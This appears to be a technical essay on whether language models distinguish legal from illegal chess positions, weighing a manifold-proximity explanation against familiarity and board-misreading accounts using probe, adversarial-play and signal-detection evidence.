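Their result weakens the account but does not refute it. They examined tokens one at a time, before the model's layers combine them, and the embedding of a whole chess position could have a more regular structure than the embeddings of its parts. Hu and colleagues measured neither kind of embedding. The first version of the account makes assumptions about the distance between a legal position and its illegal neighbour, the thickness of the learned manifold and the entropy of the output.

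### Rare inputs and uncertain answers

The account also switches between two largely unrelated probabilities. The probability of the input, *p*(*x*), is high for familiar positions and low for strange ones. The probability of an answer given the input, *p*(*y* | *x*), determines what the model writes. The manifold and the energy well concern *p*(*x*), while the entropy formula and the scores concern *p*(*y* | *x*).

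A small *p*(*x*) does not make a refusal likely. Suppose a model gives a legal FEN a probability of 10^−20 and an illegal neighbour 10^−26, so that the illegal one is a million times rarer. Suppose too that a number follows 90% of the time in both cases. The probability of the FEN and a number together is then 9 × 10^−21 for the legal position and 9 × 10^−27 for the illegal one. The probability of a number given the FEN is the quotient

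*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*x*, *y*) / *p*(*x*),

which is 0.9 for both. The division removes the difference in rarity. For a strange input to produce "null", the model must have learned to connect strangeness with that answer, through its training or through instructions such as those in the prompt.

One could add the connection from outside by training a second model to estimate *p*(*x*) and refusing every input for which the estimate is too low. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) describes this old proposal and tests whether such estimates can distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Nalisnick and colleagues trained one model, Glow, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on pictures of house numbers from another collection, SVHN.

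The model gave the house numbers a higher probability than new pictures from CIFAR-10, the dataset it was trained on. It needed an average of 3.46 bits per colour value to encode the CIFAR-10 pictures and 2.39 bits for the house numbers, and fewer bits mean a higher probability. A picture has 3,072 colour values, so the difference comes to about 3,300 bits per picture. The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. It also happened with PixelCNN, which predicts an image one piece at a time, much as a language model predicts text. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 pictures a higher probability than house numbers.

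An unfamiliar input can be more probable than a familiar one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. Nobody will ever see it, because there are so many more sequences with about 600 heads, although each is less probable. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the image models fail because typical inputs, like typical sequences of tosses, need not be the ones with the highest probability density.

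Kamkari and colleagues give a geometric explanation for images. Probability is density multiplied by volume, so a region can have a very high density and still contain almost no probability if it is thin enough. In a simplified version of their example, a model places 99% of its probability around a flat sheet and 1% around a line far away. Each has a width of 1 along its long directions and 0.001 in the others. The density at the centre of the line is then about ten times the density at the centre of the sheet, although only one sample in a hundred comes from the line. So a model can assign a high density to simple data, which vary in fewer directions, even if it hardly ever generates them.

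This explanation depends on continuous data and doesn't apply directly to text, where every string has an actual probability and volume plays no role. The coin example does apply to text. The g1 position consists mostly of empty ranks, each written as `8/`, and after a few of these another is easy to predict. A language model may well give that string a higher probability than a legal middlegame with thirty pieces on unusual squares. A threshold on *p*(*x*) would then reject the legal position first.

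Describing the manifold as an energy well does not avoid this problem. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) lists energy-based models among those trained by likelihood, and notes that such models often give unfamiliar data a higher likelihood than familiar data, particularly when the unfamiliar data are simple. Higher likelihood corresponds to lower energy, so unfamiliar data can lie at the bottom of the well.

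Replacing probability with distance or entropy wouldn't solve the problem either. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) examine detectors that flag an input when a model is uncertain about it or when the model's internal features for it lie far from those of the training data. They argue that both kinds of detector measure something other than unfamiliarity, since a familiar input can be hard to judge and an unfamiliar one can lie close to the training data. For example, a sharp middlegame is legal but hard to evaluate, while the starting position with Black to move is illegal but differs by one letter of notation from the most familiar position in chess.

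### A material counter makes the same mistake

A far simpler explanation is that a function defined for every input always returns a value, whether or not that value makes sense. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) gives the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs, which still returns an answer for a picture of a pizza.

The chess equivalent fits on one line. Let each letter stand for the number of pieces of that kind, with capitals for White:

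score = 100(P − p) + 300(N − n) + 300(B − b) + 500(R − r) + 900(Q − q)

This material counter returns +100 cp for the ending with a White pawn on e2. It still returns +100 cp without the Black king, because the formula doesn't include kings. It also returns +100 cp for the g1 position. The counter has no embeddings or manifold, and it was not trained on data. It evaluates illegal positions because it has no rule for rejecting them.

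The first version of *Beyond Accuracy* explains Stockfish's score of +511 cp for the g1 position in much the same way. It argues that the engine scored the position as an ordinary ending with an extra pawn because its evaluation doesn't check legality. Hu and colleagues don't say why the language models that returned ordinary scores for the same position need a different explanation.

Unlike the material counter, language models can write "null", and the prompt told them when to do so. A fair rival to the manifold account has to include this. Suppose a model has learned to turn FENs into scores, and the prompt adds a check for faults. When the check finds a fault, "null" becomes the most probable start of the score field. When it misses one, a number remains the most probable start, as for any other position. The table compares the predictions of each explanation.

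| | Manifold account | Material counter | Evaluator with an imperfect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often illegal positions get a score | More often near the legal set | Always | More often when the fault is hard to notice |
| Score after the Black king disappears | Close to the score before | Exactly the same | Close to the score before, if the check misses the fault |
| Certainty about the answer | Flat near the legal set | No probabilities to compare | Depends on how the check works |

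A score that barely changes when the king is removed therefore can't distinguish the manifold account from its rivals. How often the models give a score does rule out the idea that they only count material, because every model rejected at least some positions. But it can't distinguish the manifold account from an imperfect legality check if positions farther from the manifold also have more obvious faults.

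A better experiment would remove the Black king from both a well-known opening position and a random arrangement of the same pieces, so that the fault stays the same and only the familiarity of the rest of the board changes. If the manifold account is right, the model should give a score more often for the opening, which lies closer to the positions it was trained on. A check that only looks for a `k` in the text should detect the missing king equally often in both. The experiment would not rule out a third possibility, that the model misreads the familiar opening as having a king on its usual square.

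### What the revision keeps

In the revised version, Hu and colleagues replace the geometric account of illegal positions with a statement that their data "do not identify the cause" of the differences between models. They list three possible contributors: training after the initial phase that teaches models to refuse invalid input, reasoning settings, and providers' filters.

A manifold does remain in the paper, but for another purpose. The "manifold misalignment" hypothesis concerns legal positions after a rotation by 180 degrees. Without pawns or castling rights, a rotated position has the same value as the original, because the remaining pieces move alike in all directions. In the paper's notation, *z*ₛ is the embedding of the original and *z*₍g·s₎ that of the rotated position, and a consistent model would compute the same score from both:

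*h*(*z*ₛ) ≈ *h*(*z*₍g·s₎)

Each model scored a position and its rotated version within 300 cp of each other in at most 10.6% of its 500 pairs. Together, the six models gave 1,367 null answers to rotated positions, compared with 355 to the same positions before rotation. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may treat the two FENs as unrelated inputs, in effect applying one function to original positions and a less accurate one to rotated positions.

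These null answers create a problem for the dropped account. The rotated positions are legal, so their distance from the legal manifold is zero, yet the models gave no score for about 46% of them. A defender could reply that rotated positions lie outside the *learned* manifold because models seldom encounter White's pieces at the far end of the board. That is reasonable, but it means the models do have something like a rejection boundary, based on familiarity rather than legality.

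The old and new hypotheses also give opposite explanations for the model's errors. Under the old one, the embeddings for illegal positions are too close to others, so the model gives the same kind of answer to inputs it should distinguish. Under the new one, the model gives different answers to rotated positions that it should treat alike, possibly because their embeddings are not connected enough. Both could be true of the same model, but without measurements, one can always choose distances that fit the answers after seeing them.

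Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in the revised version. They could not inspect the embedding space, and they write that distinguishing misalignment from a simpler cause, the memorization of short runs of tokens, would require analyzing embeddings or training probes on a model's internal activations. Commercial interfaces like the ones they used don't give access to those embeddings or activations, so the measurements have to be made on models whose weights are public.

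## Are illegal positions close to legal ones inside a model?

On the board, an illegal position can differ from a legal one by less than a single move would change it. Inside a model, the distance between the two depends on how the layers process the input, and Hu and colleagues don't measure it in either version of their paper. The most relevant measurements come from tic-tac-toe. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) found that impossible boards lie near similar legal ones, although a simple classifier can tell them apart perfectly.

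### Counting the squares that change

One way to turn a board into numbers is to give each square a list of 13 entries, one for each of the twelve kinds of piece and one for "empty". The entry that applies is 1 and the others are 0 (a one-hot code). The whole board becomes 64 × 13 = 832 numbers. When a square changes, one entry falls from 1 to 0 and another rises from 0 to 1, which adds 2 to the squared distance. Two boards that differ on *n* squares are therefore √(2*n*) apart.

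| Change | Squares changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Give the move to the other side | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the Black king | 1 | 1.41 |
| Make an ordinary move or capture | 2 | 2 |
| Shift a White pawn from g2 to g1 | 2 | 2 |
| Castle | 4 | 2.83 |
| Rotate a board with ten pieces by 180 degrees | up to 20 | up to 6.32 |

Every legal move changes at least two squares, but removing a king changes only one, so the resulting illegal board is closer to the original than any position one legal move away. The first row shows an extreme case. The starting position with Black to move is illegal, but its distance from the normal starting position is zero because this code records only the pieces.

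The code also adds candidates for the legal position nearest to the one with the pawn on g1. Emptying g1 or replacing the pawn with a White knight, bishop, rook or queen changes one square. All five resulting positions are legal and 1.41 away, closer than the one with the pawn on g2. If one ignores the move counters, White wins with the rook or queen and the other three are draws. A model that took its score from the nearest legal positions would have to combine three draws and two wins.

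These distances help explain why the proximity claim seemed plausible. In the first version of their paper, Hu and colleagues place a board without its king close to legal ones in the embedding space and a rotated board far away. The square count gives the same order, with 1.41 for the missing king and up to 6.32 for the rotation. But the square count describes the board itself, while the claim is about the numbers inside a model that reads the board as text.

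### How layers stretch and shrink distances

Each layer of a network transforms the numbers it receives, and this can enlarge some differences and remove others. Suppose one unit adds up the 64 entries for a Black king. The sum is 1 on every legal board, 0 if the king is missing and 2 if there are two. Suppose too that the layer multiplies this sum by 10 and passes it on together with the original 832 numbers. The board without a Black king is now

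√(2 + 10²) ≈ 10.1

away from its legal original. Two successive positions of a game are still 2 apart, because each contains one Black king. A single layer has moved the illegal board five times as far away as the next position in the game.

A layer can also erase the difference between a legal position and an illegal one. If it passes on only the material balance, which doesn't count kings, two boards that differ only in their kings become identical, and no later layer can distinguish them. Training determines which differences survive, so input distances alone don't show whether illegal positions are close to legal ones inside a model.

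Input distance predicts a model's behaviour poorly even among legal positions, as the scores in the first version of *Beyond Accuracy* show. Hu and colleagues compared the scores each model gave to the two positions in a pair. In one set of pairs, the positions were one move apart. In another, the second position was the first mirrored left to right. A further set came from the rotation test. Mirroring and rotation both move every piece, so a mirrored board with ten pieces can be as far from the original as a rotated one.

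| Model | One move apart | Mirrored | Rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 318 | 196 | 627 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 329 | 95 | 726 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 400 | 235 | 997 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 559 | 747 | 855 |
| GPT-5.1 | 298 | 181 | 2,531 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 767 | 517 | 1,047 |

GPT-5.1's two scores differed by an average of 181 centipawns for mirrored boards and 2,531 for rotated ones. For five of the six models, the scores also differed less between mirror images than between positions one move apart.

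The experiment's design partly explains this result. The researchers chose one-move pairs whose Stockfish scores differed by at least 100 cp, so a good evaluator should also give the two positions different scores. A few scores of 10,000 cp for forced mates can also inflate an average, and the sets contain different kinds of positions. Even so, the number of changed squares does not easily explain the gap between mirrored and rotated boards. Familiarity may explain it better, because mirroring a board keeps each side's pieces at their own end, unlike rotating it.

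### Close sets can still be separable

If two parallel sheets of graph paper are a millimetre apart, with dots at matching points every centimetre, each dot's nearest neighbour is on the other sheet. A flat plane between the sheets still separates the two sets of dots without error, even though a map of nearest neighbours would make them look thoroughly mixed.

In the one-hot code, planes like this separate legal boards from some of the violations in the chess test. The Black king entries sum to 1 on a legal board and 0 on a board without a Black king, so the plane where the sum equals 0.5 separates them. The 32 entries for pawns of either colour on the first and eighth ranks sum to 0 on every legal board and to at least 1 on a board with a pawn on either rank, so a plane at 0.5 works here too.

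Other violations are harder to separate from legal positions. A legal board has exactly one Black king, so it lies between boards with none and boards with two, and separating it from both takes two planes. Whether a king is in check depends on where several pieces are relative to each other, which no sum over single squares can capture.

A model could therefore learn to reject illegal positions even if they are close to legal ones. For several violations that the prompt named, even the crudest description of the board is enough to draw a boundary between legal and illegal positions. The manifold account has to explain why a model would fail to learn this boundary, or would learn it and not use it. Closeness could make the boundary steeper and so harder to learn, but the king counter example shows that one layer can increase the distance between legal and illegal positions.

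Researchers look for such planes by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on a model's activations, which are the numbers its layers pass on. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights so that illegal boards get high totals and legal boards get low ones.

The usual measure of success is the area under the curve (AUC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen illegal board gets a higher total than a randomly chosen legal one. Suppose three illegal boards get 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two legal boards get 0.5 and 0.1. Five of the six illegal-legal pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the totals, so it can be perfect even when the distances are very small. If every illegal board had a total of 0.501 and every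 legal board 0.499, the AUC would still be 1.

### Impossible boards in tic-tac-toe

Tic-tac-toe has few enough boards to list them all. Each of the nine squares can contain an X, an O or nothing, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 boards, and 5,478 of them can occur in a legal game. Legal boards therefore make up more than a quarter of the total, whereas chess positions are a small fraction of all strings of text.

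Nagar and Tan studied three small open models: two versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. They trained the models to choose moves by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that generates several answers to the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The larger Qwen model eventually chose a legal move on every test board described in words. They also had 5,000 unreachable boards that none of the models had seen in training.

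To see how the boards were arranged inside the model, Nagar and Tan used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as combinations of a few features. They then flattened the result into a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. Unreachable boards appeared near clusters of legal boards with similar rows, columns or diagonals. So something close to the claim that illegal positions lie near legal ones is true of these models, at least on the map.

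However, this kind of map is weak evidence about distance. Nagar and Tan don't report how far the unreachable boards are from the legal ones in the full space, and t-SNE does not preserve long distances. Flattening can also hide a gap, just as the two sheets of graph paper look like one from above.

Probes trained on the original activations of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model separated legal from unreachable boards with an AUC of 1.00 in every layer examined. The result was the same before and after reinforcement learning, so the model didn't acquire this information by learning to play. To check that the probes weren't flexible enough to fit any labels, the researchers retrained them on shuffled labels 999 times, and the best AUC was 0.56. Probes for the strategic situation, such as whether a player must block a line, reached an AUC of only about 0.69 with the correct labels.

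Nagar and Tan warn that piece counts partly explain the perfect score. X moves first, so a legal board has either as many Xs as Os or one more. Of all 19,683 boards, 13,637 break this rule. Only 568 unreachable boards obey it, and they are impossible for other reasons, such as a completed line for each player. If the 5,000 boards in the study are all different, at least 4,432 of them break the rule.

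A probe that detected only wrong piece counts would have an AUC of about 0.94 if the set included all 568 unreachable boards with valid counts and the probe had to guess on them. The actual score of 1.00 therefore suggests that the activations contain more than piece counts, unless the set includes hardly any of those 568 boards or the prompts for unreachable boards differ in some other way. Detecting a wrong count is a legitimate way to detect illegality, much like noticing a second king in chess, but it provides little evidence about positions that pass every simple check and are illegal only because of their history.

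Despite this information, the trained models gave ordinary moves for unreachable boards, just as they did for legal ones. Nagar and Tan treat this as an illustration, not as evidence of what the models know about the rules, because the training never asked the models to report illegal boards. Every valid answer was a number that stood for a move, so a model that declined to answer would have lost reward. The chess prompt, by contrast, explicitly asked for null. The tic-tac-toe result shows that information about illegality can be present without affecting the answer, but it doesn't show whether the same thing happens when a prompt asks for a legality check.

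It remains unknown whether the legality signal that Nagar and Tan's probe found has any influence on the model's output. They did not test this, but another experiment in their study shows how one could. They took 100 pairs of legal boards that differed in the place of one piece and had different best moves. While the model processed one board, they replaced its activations at a single layer with those from the other board. At layer 25 of 28, this made the model choose the other board's best move in 66 of 100 cases, compared with 10 without the replacement. The same replacement at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect, although probes can recover a good deal of information about the board from the middle layers.

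Rotated or reflected versions of the same board had more similar activations than unrelated boards from the same stage of the game, with an AUC of 0.70, though shared piece counts and lines account for part of that. The model's moves on two such boards corresponded in only 56.7% of pairs from groups it had trained on, and in 57.7% of pairs from groups it hadn't. Boards that are equivalent under the rules can therefore have somewhat similar activations and still lead to different decisions.

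### Legal openings that a model has not seen

Chess also provides evidence from the opposite case, positions that are legal but unfamiliar. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 small models only on chess games. Each has 86 million parameters and the design of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Their input is a list of moves such as `e2e4` instead of a FEN, and they learn to continue the list.

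The training games came from six collections, three of random legal moves and three of purposeful play. The largest collection of purposeful play had 16 million human games from Lichess. The researchers trained models on each collection using four methods, including standard next-token prediction.

One paper calls a model sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence that leaves one available. A single counterexample disproves soundness, so the paper uses programs that search for one. Each program plays White, makes only legal moves, and wins if the model replies with an illegal move. The strongest program checks every legal move for White and plays the one after which the model gives the highest probability to a single illegal reply.

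Models trained on the large collections chose legal moves more than 99.7% of the time on ordinary test games, but none of them was sound. The strongest attack succeeded in at least 97% of cases against models trained on random games. These successes include replies that wrongly declare the game over, which one model trained on 10 million random games gave slightly more often than illegal moves.

The standard model trained on Lichess games seemed much more robust, and the strongest attack succeeded against it only about 38.5% of the time. But those attacks began after openings taken from the model's training games. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the attacks after openings made of random legal moves.

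| Opening before the attack | White plays at random | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from training games | 10.7% | about 38.5% |
| 20 random moves | 24.4% | 66.7% |
| 40 random moves | 36.0% | 78.5% |
| 60 random moves | 49.5% | 86.4% |

The percentages are the share of games in which the model broke the rules. After 60 random moves, 30 by each side, the model broke them in about half the games, even though its opponent had no plan.

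Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the model had looked sound because its games tended to stay in familiar positions. Training on purposeful games teaches a model to put most of its probability on a few strong moves, which are nearly always legal in familiar positions. It can continue a known opening correctly without applying the rules that make the moves legal. After a random opening, the patterns it learned from good play no longer apply, and gaps in its grasp of the rules can lead to illegal moves.

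The comparison is flawed because the random openings are also longer than the familiar ones, so some of the increase could come from having to track more moves. The opponent's play also matters. When White played the model's own most probable moves, the failure rate fell from 28.7% after familiar openings to 20.3% after 20 random moves, and rose to 35.1% only after 60. This roughly fits the idea that such moves lead the game back towards familiar patterns, although many of these failures were false endings rather than illegal moves.

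The model's reliability varied greatly across the positions in this experiment, even though all of them are legal and so have zero distance from the legal set. The region where the model behaves reliably leaves out many legal positions, whereas under the manifold account the learned region is the legal set plus a margin around it. Like the null answers to rotated boards in the 2025 chess test, this suggests that familiarity may matter more than closeness to the legal set.

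These models choose moves instead of scoring positions, and they are tiny compared with GPT-5.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the result appeared with the newer LLaMA design as well as with GPT-2. Balogh and Jelasity trained another 24 models with the LLaMA design, and the strongest attack succeeded against the standard Lichess model among them 65.9% of the time after familiar openings.

### A readable board that does not guide the moves

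Balogh and Jelasity also used probes to reconstruct the board, square by square, from a model's last layer. In earlier work, including 2023 studies of models trained on Othello, researchers had argued that the board found by such probes influences a model's moves. If so, an opponent that makes the probe's board as wrong as possible should also cause the model to make many illegal moves.

The attack made the probe's board less accurate, but it was usually much weaker than the strongest attack and often weaker than random play. When it did lead to an illegal move, the probe's board usually did little to explain the move. For the standard Lichess model, only 19.3% of those illegal moves would have been legal on the board that the probe reconstructed. The rest could have been ruled out from that board.

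The researchers also trained some models jointly with their probes, hoping the models would keep better track of the board. The probes became almost perfect, but the models hardly became sounder. After 20 random moves, the strongest attack succeeded against the jointly trained Lichess model in 65.9% of games, compared with 66.7% for the standard one.

The explanation seems to be that reconstructing the board and choosing a move depend on the activations in different ways. Balogh and Jelasity calculated the direction in which a small change in the activations would most affect the error, once for the probe and once for the choice of move. In all 24 models the two directions were almost at right angles. A change that improves the reconstructed board therefore has almost no immediate effect on the move.

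The chess results extend the warning from tic-tac-toe, where a probe detected illegality in models that had never been trained to report it. The chess models were trained on games with no illegal moves, yet they still made moves that the board decoded by a probe would have ruled out. If a probe on a larger model perfectly separated legal from illegal FENs, it would refute the idea that the two are indistinguishable inside the model, but it would not show that the model uses the distinction when it fills in the score field.

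### How to test the proximity claim in chess

The 500 illegal positions in the 2025 test can't confirm that closeness causes the scores. According to the revised version of the paper, Hu and colleagues built them from six fixed patterns and did not vary distance from legality as a separate factor. Most of the positions break more than one rule. If models scored boards with many faults less often than boards with one, the reason could be the greater distance from legal positions or the greater number of faults to notice.

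A better test would start from a legal position such as this one, in an open model whose activations researchers can inspect:

`8/4k3/8/4p3/8/8/4P3/4K3 w - - 0 1`

Deleting the Black king changes `4k3` to `8`, and deleting the Black pawn changes `4p3` to `8`. Both deletions change one square and make the same kind of edit to the text, but only deleting the king makes the position illegal. One could measure how far each deletion moves the activations at each layer. If both move them about the same distance, the illegal position is about as close to the original as the legal one is, as the proximity claim requires. If deleting the king moves them much farther, the model has amplified the difference.

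Even a small distance would not establish the cause. Repeating the measurement on several hundred positions whose only fault is a missing king would show whether the model more often scores those closest to their legal originals. Researchers could then replace the activations of an illegal board with those of its legal original, one layer at a time, and see where a null answer turns into a number. That would locate the information the model uses to reject a position, which neither a distance nor a probe can do.

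## Do models misjudge legality or misread the board?

A model that scores an illegal position may have read the board correctly and missed the violation, or it may have misread the board and scored a different, legal position. The clearest evidence comes from the opposite mistake, false rejection, in which a model calls a legal position illegal. In the revised version of their paper, Hu and colleagues report that six models did this 1,324 times on legal positions rotated by 180 degrees. In 818 of these cases, the models reported an extra king that was not on the board.

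### Legal positions turned around

The researchers made 500 test positions by playing random moves and then removing all the pawns. Rotating the board doesn't change the value of a position without pawns, apart from the effect of any castling rights.

The first version of the paper illustrates the idea with White's king on d2 and rook on d1 against Black's king on d5. In FEN, turning this board by 180 degrees simply reverses the first field, character by character:

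`8/8/8/3k4/8/8/3K4/3R4 w - - 0 1`

`4R3/4K3/8/8/4k3/8/8/8 w - - 0 1`

In both positions, White has a king and rook against a bare king and wins. In the second, White's pieces stand at the top of the board, where Black's usually are. This is rare but legal, because kings and rooks can move to the far end of the board during a long game.

The revised version sorts each model's 500 pairs by outcome. A "mate score" in the table is a score above 10,000 centipawns for either side, which indicates a forced mate. Stockfish found no mate in any of these positions at the depth the researchers used. "Unanswered" covers null answers and failed calls.

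| Model | Scores within 300 cp | Scores further apart | At least one mate score | One position unanswered | Both unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 14 | 352 | 9 | 110 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 32 | 274 | 144 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 32 | 178 | 234 | 38 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 8 | 24 | 258 | 195 | 15 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 45 | 42 | 68 | 277 | 68 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 53 | 51 | 9 | 246 | 141 |

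Only 154 of the 3,000 pairs (5.1%) got two scores that roughly agreed. GPT-5.1 usually scored both positions but gave conflicting scores, Claude and DeepSeek often reported a forced mate, and Grok left at least one position unanswered in 387 of its 500 pairs.

Most of the null answers were for rotated positions, with 1,367 compared to 355 for the same positions before rotation. The prompt also let models leave out the score when they were merely uncertain, but this explains few of the 1,367, because in all but 43 the model called the position illegal or impossible.

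Models gave about a quarter as many null answers for the unrotated positions as for the rotated ones, although both kinds come from random play and have no pawns. Hu and colleagues accept that the oddness of such positions may be part of the reason for the null answers, but it seems unlikely to explain this difference. The mirror test, which leaves each army at its own end of the board, also suggests that rotation matters. Counting both positions of each pair, models left 9.9% of positions unanswered in that test and 30.5% in the rotation test. The comparison is rough because the mirrored positions have pawns.

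In 223 of the pairs, the original position also has castling rights that the rotated one lacks. This can change the value slightly, but it shouldn't make the rotated position look illegal, since its FEN lists fewer castling rights that the board could contradict. Hu and colleagues suggest repeating the test with pawnless positions that come from real games and have no castling rights, and adding rotations of 90 and 270 degrees.

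### How well null answers track legality

Signal detection theory offers a way to compare these rates with the rejections of illegal positions. It treats each position as producing some amount of suspicion in the model, which returns null when the suspicion passes a threshold. The amounts vary from position to position, and the theory assumes that they follow a bell curve for each type of position, with equal spread. The sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of two curves, measured in standard deviations:

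d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of illegal positions that get a null answer and *F* is the share of legal positions that do. The function *z* turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. If a model returned null equally often for legal and illegal positions, d′ would be 0.

Adding up the answers of all six models gives 3,000 queries of each type:

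| Positions | Null answers | Share | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal | 2,195 | 73.2% | 0.62 |
| Legal, rotated | 1,367 | 45.6% | −0.11 |
| Legal, before rotation | 355 | 11.8% | −1.18 |

For illegal positions against unrotated legal ones, d′ is 0.62 + 1.18 = 1.80. Against rotated legal ones, it is only 0.62 + 0.11 = 0.73. Converted to AUC, the measure used for probes, these values mean that an illegal position would look more suspicious than an unrotated legal one about 90% of the time, and more suspicious than a rotated legal one about 70% of the time. Rotation alone moves a legal position about 60% of the way towards the illegal ones on the d′ scale.

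Unlike a simple difference in percentages, d′ separates how well the models distinguish illegal positions from legal ones from how readily they reject any position. If the models lowered their threshold for rejection by one standard deviation, they would return null for about 95% of illegal positions and 43% of unrotated legal ones. The rejection rate for illegal positions would look much better, but d′ would still be 1.80 because the models would be no better at telling the positions apart.

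These values are rough. Pooling models with different thresholds can make d′ too small. If one model returns null for 98% of illegal positions and 50% of legal ones, and another returns null for 50% of illegal positions and 2% of legal ones, each has a d′ of about 2.05, but their pooled shares of 74% and 26% give only 1.29. Legality is also not the only difference between the illegal set and the rotation set, because the illegal set includes boards with pawns and most of its positions break several rules. An unknown number of the null answers to illegal positions may express uncertainty rather than a verdict.

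The published counts allow a partial check by model. They show how many pairs had only one unanswered position, but not whether it was the original or the rotated one. Each model's share of such pairs is therefore an upper limit on the share in which only the rotated position went unanswered. On average, these limits are at most five percentage points too high, because the original alone went unanswered in no more than 150 of the 3,000 pairs.

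| Model | Illegal positions without a score | Rotated legal positions without a score, at most |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 90.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 54.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.2% | 35.6% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 82.2% | 69.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 44.2% | 42.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 55.6% | 77.4% |

GPT-5.1 clearly distinguished illegal positions from rotated legal ones, with a d′ of at least 1.9. Grok probably withheld a score more often from the rotated legal positions than from the illegal ones. This would be false only if Grok alone accounted for at least 109 of the 150 doubtful pairs. A null answer from Grok to an unfamiliar position is therefore almost useless for judging whether the position is legal.

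So the models do have a rejection boundary, contrary to the manifold account in the first version. But the boundary depends on how familiar a position is as well as whether it is legal, and the influence of each factor differs greatly between models.

### Kings that are not on the board

The 818 extra kings suggest how familiarity might matter. A FEN normally begins with Black's home ranks. In the rotated example above, the first two groups are `4R3/4K3`, and a model that expects Black's pieces there might take White's king for a Black one. Together with the real Black king on e4, that makes two Black kings, which is illegal. The model would have applied the rule correctly to a board it had misread, and the boundary would follow the legality of the board as the model reads it.

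Hu and colleagues favour the explanation that models misread the board. The kings' squares and colours in the error messages did not match the position, which suggests to them that "the failure begins with reading the position rather than with evaluating it".

The messages are weaker evidence than they look. The error field comes last in the answer, so the five models without reasoning had already written null before they gave a reason. The prompt also lists possible violations, starting with several kings of the same colour. A model might have written null because the string was unfamiliar, then supplied the most readily available reason. In that case, its mention of an extra king wouldn't show what it read on the board.

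Correct and false messages both name pieces and squares, so a reader has to check them against the board to tell them apart. For the position with the White pawn on g1, Gemini correctly answered "Illegal position: White pawn on the first rank (g1)." Some of the 2,195 rejections of illegal positions may be based on a king that isn't there, which would make them correct by luck.

Another way to look for misreading is to compare GPT-5.1's scores for each position before and after rotation. If the model mistook White's pieces for Black's because they stood at the top, the two scores should be about equal in size and opposite in sign. If it lost track of the position in some other way, this pattern should not appear. Hu and colleagues have published the models' answers, so the comparison needs no new queries.

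On ordinary boards, the models seem to read FEN much better. In the format test, the researchers gave each model the same 500 legal positions once as FEN and once in words, with every piece listed by square. A model that often misread the FEN should have scored many positions differently in the two formats. GPT-5.1's two scores were within 300 cp of each other for 97.4% of the positions, Claude's for 94.4%, DeepSeek's for 93.0% and Kimi's for 88.2%. The figures were much lower for Gemini (59.8%) and Grok (54.2%). Unanswered positions account for all of Kimi's shortfall and part of Gemini's and Grok's.

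The 300 cp tolerance would hide a misplaced pawn, and a model that mostly counts material would give matching scores even if it put several pieces on the wrong squares. Still, the result makes it hard to explain DeepSeek's 279 scores for illegal positions by a general inability to read FEN. Either DeepSeek reads strange boards much worse than ordinary ones, or it reads them well enough but misses or ignores the violations.

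### Questions about a visible board

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, May 2026) tested board reading more directly. The researchers asked language models about chess positions for which a program can compute the right answer. They took positions from Lichess puzzles and played 14 random legal moves from each, so that the models couldn't rely on remembered positions. They then gave the models a drawing of the board in letters and dots, with the files and ranks labelled.

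Three of the seven question types ask about the current position: whether a side can legally capture a certain piece, whether an attacked piece has a defender, and whether a piece is attacked and undefended. Two more ask about the position after one or two further moves. The last two give the model a list of moves instead of a board, and it must count the captures or find a legal move. Each type has 50 positions.

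In one condition, the models also received a FEN with two pieces swapped. The table shows the share of questions about the current position that the models answered incorrectly.

| Model | Drawing only | Drawing and false FEN |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| o3-mini | 1.3% | 12.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning | 10.7% | 18.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning | 22.7% | 26.0% |
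| Claude Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning | 33.3% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.5 without reasoning | 47.3% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 48.0% | 42.7% |

These are yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would be wrong about half the time. GPT-5.5 did hardly better than that without reasoning, but made no mistakes when it could reason first. Reasoning models also had more room to write, with 16,000 tokens for thinking on top of the 256 that models without reasoning had for their answer.

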